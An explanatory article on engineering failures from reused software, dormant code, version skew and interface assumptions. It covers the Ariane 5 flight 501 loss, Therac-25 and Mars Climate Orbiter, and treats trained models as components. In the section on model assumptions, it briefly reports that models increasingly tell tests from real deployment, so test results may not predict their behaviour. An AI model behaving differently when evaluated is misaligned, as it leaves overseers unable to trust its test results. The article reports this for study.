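# Failures from reused code, dormant features and broken interface assumptions in automated systems

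## Why working software can fail when its surroundings change

Software reuse is the practice of building a system from components that already exist. A component is any part that engineers can reuse or replace separately, such as a program module, a data file or a trained model. Reuse saves money, but years of good service are evidence only of how a component works in its old system. The same component can fail on its first day in a new system, even if nobody has changed it. It can also fail in the old system when operators switch on a function that has been unused for years or replace the part next to it. *Put it in the contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) cites press reports that losing the first Ariane 5 rocket to an error in reused software in 1996 cost half a billion dollars.

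### Assumptions and guarantees

Whether a component works correctly depends on its surroundings. A standard way to express this is an assume-guarantee contract, a pair (A, G). A is the component's operating assumptions, the conditions that must hold around it for it to work, whether or not anyone wrote them down. G is what the component then delivers. Under the definition used in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), a component fulfils its contract if it satisfies A ⇒ G ("if A holds, then G holds"). *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) counts everything outside the component as its surroundings, from the physical world to the system's other components.

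Take an invented case. A railway firm has a routine that records a train's speed, and a separate brake supervisor reads the record and brakes the train if it goes too fast. The routine keeps the speed in a single byte, a field of eight binary digits that can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. The firm's trains reach 220 km/h at most, so the field is ample. Here A is "the speed lies between 0 and 255 km/h" and G is "the stored number equals the speed". Then the firm fits the routine, unchanged, to a train that can do 300. On many machines a number too large for its field wraps round, like an old car's mileage counter passing 99,999. The field keeps the remainder after division by 256, and 300 becomes 44. The brake supervisor reads 44 km/h and leaves the brakes off. (Some programming languages stop the program with an error instead. Then the supervisor gets no reading at all, which may be better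 or worse.)

The routine still fulfils its contract, because A is false at 300 km/h and "if A, then G" requires G only when A is true. Every test the firm ran on the old trains would still pass, and so would a trial run of the new train at 250 km/h. The system contained a latent fault from the day it was installed. A latent fault is an error that has no effect until particular conditions arise, in this case a speed of 256 km/h or more.

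The damage also appears in a different place from the fault. The brake supervisor's own contract assumes that the number in the field is the true speed. In a system of many components, one component's guarantee serves as the next one's assumption, so a single false assumption can invalidate guarantees several steps away, in parts that nobody changed. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) explains that contracts are attractive because engineers can analyse each component by itself. But somebody still has to check the assumptions against the real surroundings, and check them again whenever those surroundings change.

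*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) starts from the formula D, S ⊨ R, which Zave and Jackson introduced for whole systems. It means that, given the domain assumptions D, a machine that meets its specification S satisfies the requirements R. A failure occurs under different conditions, D′, in which the same S no longer satisfies R, and an engineer can respond by changing any of the three. In the train example, the firm can change S and store the speed in two bytes, which can hold numbers up to 65,535. It can change R and accept a record that stops at 255, if no other component needs more. Or it can tighten D by documenting that the routine is for trains slower than 256 km/h, which requires no change to the code but works only if the next engineer reads the documentation.

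Jézéquel and Meyer want the assumption written in the code itself as a precondition, a line at the head of the routine that states what its input must satisfy. They also defend programmers who leave out a check after analysis has shown that the condition cannot arise, since a program that tested for every impossible event would do no useful work. These positions are compatible because writing an assumption down takes no computing time, even where testing it on every run would.

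### Four ways the match breaks

The fast train is an example of changed surroundings. The component stays the same, but the speed, traffic volume, input file size or user habits move outside the range its designers expected.

A component can also stay in place and start running again after a long time unused. Programmers often install a function before they want anyone to use it, and control it with a feature flag, a stored or transmitted setting that determines which of several code paths runs. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes a team rewriting one algorithm of a simulation game. The program contains both the old and new versions, and an "if" statement reads the flag to choose between them. The team can change the game's behaviour by changing the setting, without installing anything. It can turn the new version on for one per cent of players first, watch the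 results, and turn it off again.

The drawback of a feature flag is that the unused path remains in the program. Dormant code is code that is installed and able to run but not in normal use. Hodgson notes that teams use flags to ship unfinished and untested code in this state, and some of it may never run. He advises that a flag for releasing a feature should generally last no more than a week or two, though some others, such as the "kill switches" operators use to turn off non-vital functions under heavy load, may stay almost indefinitely. A stale flag is one that remains after the decision it was made for has been settled.

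While the code lies dormant, the rest of the system keeps changing. Suppose the railway firm once had a depot test that ran the motors at full power while a separate interlock held the brakes on. The firm retired the test and switched off its flag. Years later it removed the interlock, which nothing in service still needed. If someone switches the flag back on, the motors will run at full power without the interlock to hold the brakes on. Ordinary tests will not reveal this because they run the system as it normally runs. Hodgson shows how to write automated tests that try a function with its flag off and then on. This takes little effort for one flag, but ten flags allow 1,024 combinations.

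Version skew occurs when different versions of the same software, configuration or data are in use at once. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to upgrade a service that runs on many servers. In a full-stop upgrade, operators shut down the whole service and restart every server with the new version. In a rolling upgrade, they upgrade the servers in turn to keep the service running, so old and new versions exchange messages for a while. Suppose the railway firm sends its trains' speeds to such a service and is switching from one byte per speed to two. The number 300 occupies two bytes with the values 1 and 44. A server still running the old version reads only one byte, so it will take the speed to be 1 or 44, depending on which byte arrives first. Both versions may work correctly alone, and Zhang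 and colleagues point out that the usual test tools run only one version at a time.

A full-stop upgrade does not remove the problem entirely, because the new version must still read the old version's files. Rolling back to the old version may not help either, because the new version may have already damaged the stored data.

The remaining mismatch can occur without any change over time. It arises at an interface, the point where one component passes data or commands to another, when the sender and receiver interpret the same data differently. If the speed routine outputs 100 in kilometres per hour and a display treats the number as miles per hour, the driver sees a speed about 60 per cent too high. Zhang and colleagues distinguish syntax errors, where the receiver cannot parse the data, from semantic errors, where it parses the data but then mishandles it. A syntax error usually causes a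 visible breakdown. A wrong unit is harder to detect because the format is correct and the value is plausible, so checking either one does not reveal the error.

These four problems can occur together. For example, a rolling upgrade that changes the unit of a field causes both version skew and a conflict of meaning among the servers.

### Trained models as components

Programmers write an ordinary program as a list of instructions, whereas a trained model gets its behaviour from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual design, in which data passes through layers of connected nodes and each connection has a strength, or weight. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the desired one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, over billions or trillions of examples. The result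 is a very large collection of numbers. A saved copy of them is called a checkpoint, which others can use to run the model or train it further.

Few organisations develop a leading model from scratch. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system this way at hundreds of millions of dollars. A hospital group that wants a model for its own scans will more likely take an existing checkpoint and continue training it on a smaller set of radiological images. This form of reuse is called fine-tuning, and the new model starts from all the weights of the old one.

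Many applications call a model over a network instead of containing one. The developer's program sends a request to the provider's application programming interface (API) with the name of a model, some instructions (the prompt) and the user's text. The provider's computers run the model and return an answer. *LIDL* (2026) explains that the behaviour of such software depends on the model's outputs, the prompts and the context at the moment of use, as well as on the code. Providers may also add other components around the model, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests.

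OpenAI's list of accepted model names includes both "gpt-4o" and "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". A name without a date can serve as an alias, which the provider can point to a different model without any change in the application. A dated name refers to a pinned snapshot, which is meant to keep the behaviour the same. OpenAI's API reference, in a copy hosted by Apidog, classes changes in a model's response to the same prompt between snapshots as "backwards-compatible", and advises developers to pin a version and write their own tests. The promise of compatibility therefore covers the format of requests and responses, and leaves out much of what an application depends on. Pinning also has limits. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers change weights, safety policies and serving systems while the address the application calls stays the same. Snapshots also do not last forever, and OpenAI's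 list marks several names as deprecated, with shutdown dates in July and August 2026.

### Why a model's assumptions are harder to state

Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, compares two functions. One computes tax deductions. Its description names the section of the tax code to follow and requires the income to be positive, so a programmer elsewhere in the company can rely on the function without reading its code. The other takes an audio file and has the description "Return the text spoken within the audio file." This states the purpose but not how much noise the recording may contain, which accents the function covers or how many wrong words are too many. Kästner argues that this gap is inherent, since developers use machine learning for functions they do not know how to specify. They judge the result by its average performance on test data.

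Both parts of the contract have become less precise. The guarantee G is now a success rate, and the assumption A is now something like "inputs resemble the test data", which no line of code can check exactly. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) note in *Specifications* that developers can now make a language model answer in a fixed format. This fixes the syntax of the interface but does much less to specify its meaning.

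Good test results may also fail to carry over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in pre-release tests and in real use, partly because many tests cover a narrow set of tasks or contain questions that were also in the training data. It adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment. When a model can do this, passing a test may not be evidence of how it will behave in any other setting.

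Engineers can search for a model's hidden assumptions by experiment. Bennaceur and colleagues tested a simulated car in which a learned detector had to spot pedestrians and an ordinary control program had to brake. They ran the simulation with different combinations of weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The failures included cases with children, with people who crossed from left to right, and with bad weather. An engineer would probably not have thought to list "pedestrians cross from right to left" as an assumption beforehand. Bennaceur and colleagues then separated failures within the intended conditions from those outside, and treated extreme fog as a sign that nobody had yet properly defined the boundary. They acknowledge that the method explores only the factors that somebody thought to vary.

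Applications built on language models also contain unwritten assumptions of their own. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that leave out some requirements. The models of the time met the missing requirement anyway in 41.1 per cent of cases, and a developer who sees the right behaviour in a test has little reason to ask for it. But such prompts were twice as likely to give worse results after the model or the prompt changed, and some of the drops in accuracy exceeded 20 per cent. Writing every requirement into the prompt did not reliably help, because requirements can conflict and the models could follow only a limited number.

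Kästner cautions against overstating the contrast with ordinary software, where complete specifications are also rare and engineers have long worked with vague ones. After a failure, though, an engineer who suspects the speed routine can open the code and find the one-byte field. Stoica and colleagues observe that tracing a model's wrong answer to its cause is far from trivial, even with every weight available.

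Kästner's chapter *From Models to Systems* recommends treating any trained model as an unreliable function and putting safeguards outside it. Its example is a toaster that uses a model to choose the toasting time. No amount of training data will rule out a bad choice, but a few lines of ordinary code can cap the time, and a thermal fuse can cut the power if the toaster gets too hot. The fuse works regardless of what the model does, as long as the current runs through it.

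## Ariane 5 and the guidance software it took from Ariane 4

Ariane 5 was the successor to the European rocket Ariane 4. Its first flight, numbered 501, left Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES appointed the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, nine experts led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, to find out why. The board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to the guidance unit, whose software was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

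### The flight of 4 June 1996

The guidance unit, or inertial reference system, measures a rocket's movements with gyroscopes and accelerometers. Its own computer calculates the rocket's velocity and its attitude, the direction it points. The main computer then steers by swivelling the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the main engine. Ariane 5 carried two guidance units with the same hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a backup.

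Before launch, each unit has to determine which way is down and which way is north. The alignment function, which does this, assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 5 it still kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. One of its results, the horizontal bias (BH), indicated how precise the alignment was and depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed.

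The software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. The floating-point format can hold much larger values than the integer format, whose maximum is 2^15 − 1, or 32,767. When BH exceeded this limit, the conversion failed and raised an exception, a signal that the processor cannot complete an instruction normally. The code had no specific handling for an exception at that point, so the unit followed its general rule of reporting a failure to the main computer, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor.

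| Seconds after the ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | Guidance units enter flight mode, and the 50-second alignment period begins |
| about 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | Backup guidance unit shuts down |
| 36.75 | Active guidance unit shuts down for the same reason |
| 39 | Rocket breaks up |
| 47 | Alignment function would have stopped |

After the active unit failed, it sent a diagnostic pattern in place of flight data. The main computer could not switch to the backup, which had already stopped, and it treated the pattern as attitude data. It calculated a large deviation that had not happened and swung the nozzles to their extreme positions to correct it. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and the force pulled the boosters away from the main stage. Their separation triggered the self-destruct system, which worked as intended.

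Misreading the pattern was an interface error in which the sender and receiver gave the same data different meanings, as in the unit mismatch that led to the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter. But the Board considered the rocket lost as soon as the second unit stopped, because no correct attitude data remained. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) reports a cost of about 1.9 billion French francs (370 million dollars) and a one-year delay to the programme.

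A wrong value of BH would probably have done no harm on Ariane 5, since nothing in flight needed it. The rocket was lost because the unit detected the error and shut down in response, whereas the danger in the train example was that nobody would notice the wrong number.

### Why the design suited Ariane 4

The alignment function kept running after liftoff because of a feature designed for rare, late stops in the countdown. On Ariane 4, the guidance units entered flight mode 9 seconds before ignition. At 5 seconds, the rocket began operations that would take several hours to reset. If controllers stopped the countdown between these two moments, they could still launch soon afterwards, but only if the guidance units were ready. A normal alignment takes 45 minutes or more, and a short launch window might close in that time. More than ten years before flight 501, the designers therefore let the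 function continue for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to regain full control of the rocket. Launch crews used the feature once, in 1989.

The project deliberately left the conversion unprotected. A protected conversion first tests whether the value fits and, if it is too large, may store 32,767 instead. Such tests take processor time, and the project had capped the workload of the unit's computer at 80 per cent to keep some capacity in reserve. Engineers examined every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH, because they judged that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels made this decision together.

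Jézéquel and Meyer hold that the analysis was right for Ariane 4 and became wrong only with the new trajectory. The Board, however, found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and it concluded that the designers had not fully understood what values BH could take after lift-off. On Ariane 4, BH did stay below the limit with an adequate margin, so the engineers were right about that rocket, but perhaps without a calculation that someone could repeat for another. The source code did not explain why BH had no protection. The Board judged that the volume of project documents had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

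The guidance unit's specification required the processor to stop after any exception, and the supplier followed it. This rule came from experience with hardware. If a part breaks at random, the unit may produce nonsense, and the safest response is to stop it and use the backup. The unit cannot restart in flight because its attitude is too difficult to recalculate. According to the Board, the Ariane programme habitually planned only for random hardware failures and treated software as correct until proven faulty.

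### What was different on Ariane 5

Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence, so it did not need the alignment function after lift-off. The project kept the function so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Board presumed that engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Such caution is reasonable, since any change can introduce a new fault. But by keeping the function, the project also kept its assumption that BH would fit in 16 bits throughout the first 40 seconds of flight.

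Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start than Ariane 4 and followed a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. The Board's report does not give the formula for BH, but a simple assumption is that BH rose in proportion to horizontal velocity. Its value on Ariane 5 would then be five times the value on Ariane 4 at the same moment, and it would stay within the limit only if the Ariane 4 value never went above 32,767 ÷ 5, or about 6,553. If BH had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, an engineer could fairly have called the margin large, because more than two-thirds of the range was unused, but BH would have exceeded the limit on Ariane 5.

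Anyone with both the limit and the trajectory could have made this comparison. But the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the guidance unit's requirements and specification. The specification also omitted the restrictions on use that resulted from how the supplier had built the unit. As a result, the limit was missing from the place where the system engineers would look for it, and the supplier had no trajectory to check it against.

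### Why the backup did not help

Let p be the chance that one guidance unit fails during a flight. The chance that both fail is p multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed. If the failures are independent, the second factor is also p, so the chance that both fail is p². If p were one in a thousand, for example, both units would fail once in a million flights. The p² estimate is reasonable for random hardware faults, because a broken part in one unit does not damage the other.

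A design fault would affect both units, because they ran the same program and sensed the same motion. An acceleration that made BH too large in one would make it too large in the other. The chance that the second unit fails once the first has failed is then 1, and two units are no safer than one. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Even a small share of such failures removes most of the benefit of a backup. If one failure in ten has a common cause, the chance of losing both units in the invented example is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate of p².

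Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, points out that adding more identical units would not have saved the flight. He argues that designers should use units of different designs unless they can prove that a system has no design faults. Using different designs helps only to the extent that they fail independently. *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997) refers to research by Leveson and Knight on errors shared by separately written versions of a program.

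Both guidance units were still working when they shut down. As a simpler remedy, the Board suggested that their computers could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude.

### Why the tests missed it

The project tested the guidance unit rigorously, under environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but did not run it through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. A test bench cannot reproduce the accelerations of a launch, but engineers can turn the unit on a rotating table and feed simulated accelerometer signals into its electronics. The Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault. The main reason nobody ran it was that the specification did not include the trajectory.

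Closed-loop simulations of the complete flight were a second opportunity. In a closed-loop test, the main computer sends steering commands to a simulated rocket, the rocket's simulated motion produces new sensor readings, and the computer responds to them. Much of the equipment was real, but software models replaced the two guidance units.

The project had originally planned to include the real units and replace the signals from their sensors with simulated ones. It changed this plan in 1992 for four reasons:

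- The project regarded the units as fully qualified by their own equipment tests.
- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough to check the navigation software.
- Engineers needed a model to simulate the ways in which a unit could break down.
- The guidance unit worked in cycles of 1 millisecond and the simulation in cycles of 6, which complicated the connection and could reduce precision further.

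The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but disagreed with the decision to leave the unit out of the system test. Engineers could have demonstrated the guidance system's precision by analysis and computer simulation, and used the closed-loop test to check whether the real equipment worked together. The first reason, that the unit had already passed its equipment tests, also relied on tests that had never covered the Ariane 5 trajectory, because the specification did not include it.

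ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), a statement issued with the Board's findings, confirms that the simulations did not account for the alignment function. Some tests used the real unit with the main computer, but they checked only the electrical connections and basic communication. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory of flight 501 and reproduced the failure.

The Board recommended switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, running only software that is needed during flight. It wanted sensors to keep sending their best data after an error, and complete closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as possible. It also wanted specifications and test requirements to include trajectory data. It asked reviewers to identify the code's unwritten assumptions about values and check them against the restrictions on the equipment's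 use. It also asked them to judge whether the reasoning behind each check was sound, rather than only confirm that someone had carried it out.

ESA announced that it would act on all the recommendations. Its plan included a regular exchange in which those responsible for equipment would explain how it behaves, normally and in failure, and system engineers would explain how the rocket would use it. In such an exchange, engineers could have noticed before the flight that Ariane 5's trajectory would produce a value too large for the 16-bit limit.

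### The dispute over the lesson

Jézéquel and Meyer call the failure a "reuse specification error". They give the conversion routine the precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`. In Eiffel, the programming language they recommend, a compiler option can turn this precondition into an automatic check, which might have caught the error during testing. The check could also have stayed on in flight, though they concede that limits on processor time would probably have ruled that out. They put most weight on review, arguing that a competent quality team would have compared every call to the routine with its precondition and found the conflict. They conclude that this would probably have prevented the crash.

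Garlington, who had developed flight-control software for aircraft including the F-16 and F-22, disputes each step. The published precondition would have missed this fault because it treats BH as an integer, and the failure occurred while the software was converting BH to an integer, before the check could run. The precondition also has no lower limit, so it would accept −40,000, which does not fit in 16 bits either. Both mistakes are easy to correct, but they show that programmers can also make errors when they write an assumption down.

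His more serious objection is that reviewers might not have had the information they needed to catch the error. Engineers who had already decided that BH could not become too large might not have written the precondition at all. If they had, a reviewer would still have needed the Ariane 5 trajectory to tell whether BH would exceed the limit, and the guidance unit's specification did not contain it. The main contractor could have supplied the trajectory, but it had taken part in the decision to leave it out of the specification. An automatic check would not have helped in tests that used the wrong trajectory. In flight, it would have raised an exception, and the specification required the unit to shut down after any exception.

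In an online exchange (Meyer and Gillon, 2000), David Gillon objected that the project had reused the complete guidance unit, while Meyer was discussing the reuse of a software module. This weakens the argument about review. Jézéquel and Meyer describe Ariane 5 software calling an Ariane 4 routine, but the unit calculated and converted BH internally, with software that had already flown on Ariane 4. Reviewers looking for new calls to the routine would have found none, because the change was in the motion that the unit's sensors measured.

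Jézéquel later replied that the article was much less ambitious than Garlington suggested. He had also said that programmers can use design by contract in any language. The Board's findings support this more modest position. The Board wanted a mandatory statement of limitations for every mission-critical device, and thought such a statement would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. But it looked for this statement in the unit's specification and did not ask for it in the code. Garlington notes that, in his experience, senior system architects often prefer ordinary documents to source code. The specification seems the better place to reveal a conflict between a complete unit and the rocket around it, though a precondition in the code would still help the next programmer who works on the unit.

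Garlington favors a realistic test of the integrated system, which he argues would have caught the fault without any change to the code or the reviews. The simulations after the accident strongly support this. But the test would have needed the Ariane 5 trajectory, the same missing information that the precondition depended on.

Le Lann rejects the Board's conclusion that errors in the specification and design of the software caused the failure. The possible values of BH depend on the rocket's velocity, and he argues that programmers cannot be responsible for working out the physics of a launch. He adds that if a specialised chip had done the conversion with the same 16 bits, the flight would have failed in the same way and the Board would have called it a hardware design error.

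Le Lann blames system engineering, the work of turning a client's needs and the expected environment into a complete specification for each component. Nobody had listed the external quantities that affected the guidance unit, such as horizontal velocity, with their ranges for Ariane 5, specified that alignment should stop at lift-off, or stated how a guidance unit might fail. Le Lann wants engineers to prove that a design meets such requirements before programmers begin. In a later comment hosted by the University of Bielefeld, he adds that nobody ever intended to build a rocket with Ariane 5's technology that needed alignment after lift-off, so the debate about how to write the alignment code concerns a fictitious "Ariane 4.5".

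This is the most convincing account of where the mistake arose, because the software behaved on Ariane 5 as its designers had specified for Ariane 4. Le Lann's remedy is less certain, because a proof covers only the conditions someone includes, and the partners had deliberately left out the trajectory. A few lines of code to limit BH would also have prevented this failure, even if the programmers were not to blame for leaving them out.

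### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

Reused software can also fail because the new system lacks protection that the old one had. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses, some of them fatal, from a radiation therapy machine between June 1985 and January 1987. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had adapted software from the earlier Therac-6 and borrowed routines from the Therac-20, but chose not to duplicate all the older machines' hardware safety mechanisms. Its 1983 safety analysis left out any remaining programming errors. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator entered "x" for X-rays and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. Leveson and Turner explain that such a quick correction could leave the machine with some settings for X-rays and others for electrons. The patient should have received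 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000, and he died five months later. A second patient at the clinic died after a similar accident in April. A physicist at the University of Chicago then found the same error in the Therac-20. There it had only blown fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week when new students were practising, because independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on. The Therac-20's safety record was therefore evidence that its protective circuits worked, and it had concealed a fault in the software. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, written thirty years later, observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

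## Mars Climate Orbiter and the thruster data in the wrong unit

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft on 11 December 1998 to study the weather on Mars and relay signals from a second craft, Mars Polar Lander. On 23 September 1999 it fired its main engine to enter orbit around Mars, and about four minutes later its signal disappeared for good. The Los Angeles Times article *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* put the spacecraft's price at $125 million.

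NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to a program on the ground that wrote its results in pound-force-seconds, which the navigation software treated as newton-seconds. Unlike the Ariane 5 specification, which omitted the critical trajectory data, the specification for this program named the correct unit, but the programmers did not follow it.

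### From the thrusters to the navigation software

The orbiter held its orientation with reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. When a wheel spins faster in one direction, the craft turns in the other. Sunlight pushes slightly on a spacecraft, and if it pushes harder on one side, the wheels must keep speeding up to stop the craft from turning. Because the wheels can only spin so fast, the orbiter occasionally fired small thrusters to hold itself steady while they slowed down, a procedure NASA calls angular momentum desaturation.

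These firings also pushed the whole craft slightly off course, so the navigators had to know how strong each push was. After a firing, the craft sent data about it to Earth. A ground program called SM_FORCES ("small forces") combined this data with the manufacturer's figures for the thrusters and wrote the result to a file. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver, which had built the craft and looked after it in flight, supplied the file to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre responsible for navigation. JPL's software used the file to calculate the trajectory.

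The quantity in the file was impulse, which is force multiplied by time. Dividing the impulse J by the mass m of the craft gives the change in speed:

Δv = J / m

With J in newton-seconds and m in kilograms, Δv comes out in metres per second. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons.

Suppose one firing delivers an impulse of 1 pound-force-second while the craft still has its launch mass of 629 kg. The impulse is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the craft's speed changes by 4.45 ÷ 629 = 0.0071 metres per second. But the file contains the number 1, and the navigation software treats it as 1 newton-second. It calculates a change of only 1 ÷ 629 = 0.0016 metres per second, so the calculated trajectory leaves out the remaining 0.0055 metres per second.

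NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for the agency's staff, wrongly describes the ground software as increasing the figures by a factor of 4.45 rather than reducing them. A force is a smaller number in pounds than in newtons, and the Board found that the navigation software had underestimated the firings.

### How the errors accumulated

In the invented example, a single firing produces an error of only 5.5 millimetres per second, but the resulting position error grows over the months it takes to reach Mars. Ignoring gravity and any later correction, the craft would be about 475 metres from its calculated position after one day and 47 kilometres away after 100 days.

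Mars Climate Orbiter fired its thrusters for this purpose 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The Board explains that Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier orbiter that the same team was navigating, had symmetrical solar arrays, so the pressure of sunlight on one side largely balanced the pressure on the other. Mars Climate Orbiter had a single off-centre array, so its wheels gained speed much faster. Engineers had planned to turn the craft 180 degrees every day to cancel the build-up. Later studies concluded that this "barbecue" mode was unnecessary, and the engineers dropped it without telling the navigators.

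Frequent firings would have done little harm if the file had used the correct unit. Because it used the wrong one, every firing added an error. If each error had been the same size and in the same direction, 10 to 14 times as many firings would have made the total error 10 to 14 times as large. The actual error did not grow in exact proportion, because the firings differed and the navigators used radio tracking to correct part of the error along the way.

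The result appeared in the estimates of how close the craft would come to Mars on its first pass:

| Basis of the figure | Lowest altitude of the first pass |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, made on 15 September | 226 km |
| Estimates during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about one hour before engine start | as low as 110 km |
| Minimum that the craft could survive | 80 km |
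| Reconstruction after the loss, with the corrected unit | 57 km |

The estimates probably fell because the data was improving, rather than because the craft was changing course. In the last 24 hours, the gravity of Mars strongly affected the craft's motion, which let the navigators work out its path more accurately. At 57 km, the craft either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through it and went back into orbit around the Sun.

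### Why nobody found the error in time

A written interface specification defined the file's format and units, but NASA's case study reports that neither the programmers nor the testers used it properly. NASA's *Report on Project Management in NASA* (2000), the Board's second report, adds that some of the developers were new and inexperienced, and that the project had not given them experienced colleagues to learn from. The project had also failed to identify this part of the ground software as mission-critical, so the software did not get the level of review it needed.

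Tests of the individual module and of the navigation algorithms both missed the error. A test of SM_FORCES would pass if the tester took the expected answers from the same thruster figures in pounds, and a test of the navigation software would pass if the tester supplied made-up impulses in newton-seconds. Exposing the mismatch required running a known firing through both programs in turn and comparing the final change in speed with a separate calculation. The Board found no sign that anyone had done such an end-to-end test.

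During the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the files because they contained several format errors and specified the craft's orientation incorrectly. Lockheed Martin announced each firing by e-mail, and the navigators estimated the effects themselves. They began using correctly formatted files in April 1999. Within a week it was apparent that the files underestimated the effects of the firings.

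In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the format errors were syntax errors, and engineers fixed them because they stopped the work immediately. The wrong unit was a semantic error, which entered the trajectory calculation once the format was fixed. The repairs also took four months that the navigators could have spent comparing the files with the tracking data.

Even with readable files, tracking revealed little of the error. Navigators measure a distant craft's speed by the Doppler shift, the change in the frequency of its radio signal as it moves towards or away from Earth. The shift shows only motion along the line of sight. If a thruster pushes at an angle θ to that line, the shift shows only Δv × cos θ of the change in speed. At 80 degrees, for example, the missing 5.5 millimetres per second would appear as less than 1 millimetre per second. The thrust on Mars Climate Orbiter was mostly perpendicular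 to the line of sight. It was also mostly perpendicular to the flight path, and it lowered the altitude at which the craft would pass Mars.

The craft's own software calculated the same changes in speed correctly, in metric units, and routinely sent them to Earth. The Board found that the navigators did not know this until long after launch, and it thought that an early comparison with the tracking data might have uncovered the problem. Comparing the craft's values with those in the ground file would have been even simpler, because the two would have differed by a factor of 4.45 at every firing, whatever the angle to Earth. But the navigators had trouble getting data from the craft as well as from the file. According to NASA's second report, they were unable to receive telemetry from the ground system for almost six months.

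The navigators noticed that something was wrong. They calculated the trajectory from Doppler data, from range data (the distance to the craft) and from both together, and the Doppler-only results consistently put the craft closer to Mars. They discussed the discrepancies by e-mail but did not file a report under JPL's formal procedure for incidents, surprises and anomalies, which would have required someone to follow up. They were also short of time, because the team was running three Mars missions at once and only its leader and one navigator were handling this one.

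On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about how the firings were modelled, and the wrong unit was discovered two days later. They may have had more reason to look by then, but such a quick discovery suggests that a joint investigation in April would have had a good chance of finding the error.

### The correction that nobody made

The flight plan allowed for a fifth course correction (TCM-5) if the craft was approaching too low. Staff discussed it shortly before the engine was due to fire, but they had not completed the analysis, tests or procedures, and had no agreed criteria for going ahead. The commands already on board left no time to send the manoeuvre, carry it out and check the result. A change of orbit could also have delayed the craft's preparations to relay signals from Polar Lander, due to land in December.

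Given the available figures, the decision to continue was not obviously reckless, because the lowest estimate, 110 km, was 30 km above the survivable minimum. But that estimate was less than half the target and at least 40 km lower than the previous ones. When estimates keep falling, the error is unlikely to be random, and a margin based on the latest one is less reliable. NASA's case study concludes that TCM-5 might have saved the mission, and criticises the team for following the timetable instead of weighing the risk.

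JPL officials blamed the failure to find the error more than the error itself. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, JPL director Edward Stone spoke of "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error". The Board nevertheless named the wrong unit as the root cause and listed the missing checks among eight contributing causes. This follows from NASA's definition of a root cause as the first action or omission in the chain of events that somebody could have controlled systematically. The earliest such mistake is not necessarily the one that was easiest to prevent.

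### What came from Mars Global Surveyor

Most of the Board's evidence about reuse concerns what the navigators knew. They assumed that Mars Climate Orbiter had inherited much of its hardware and software from Mars Global Surveyor, and it appeared to the Board that this had led them to learn too little about the new craft. They had joined shortly before launch and had taken no part in the design reviews or in testing the ground software. They expected the thrusters to fire infrequently, which was reasonable for a craft with symmetrical solar arrays but wrong for this one. They also drew confidence from JPL's 30 years of success in navigating between planets, and the Board encountered a widespread view that "Orbiting Mars is routine."

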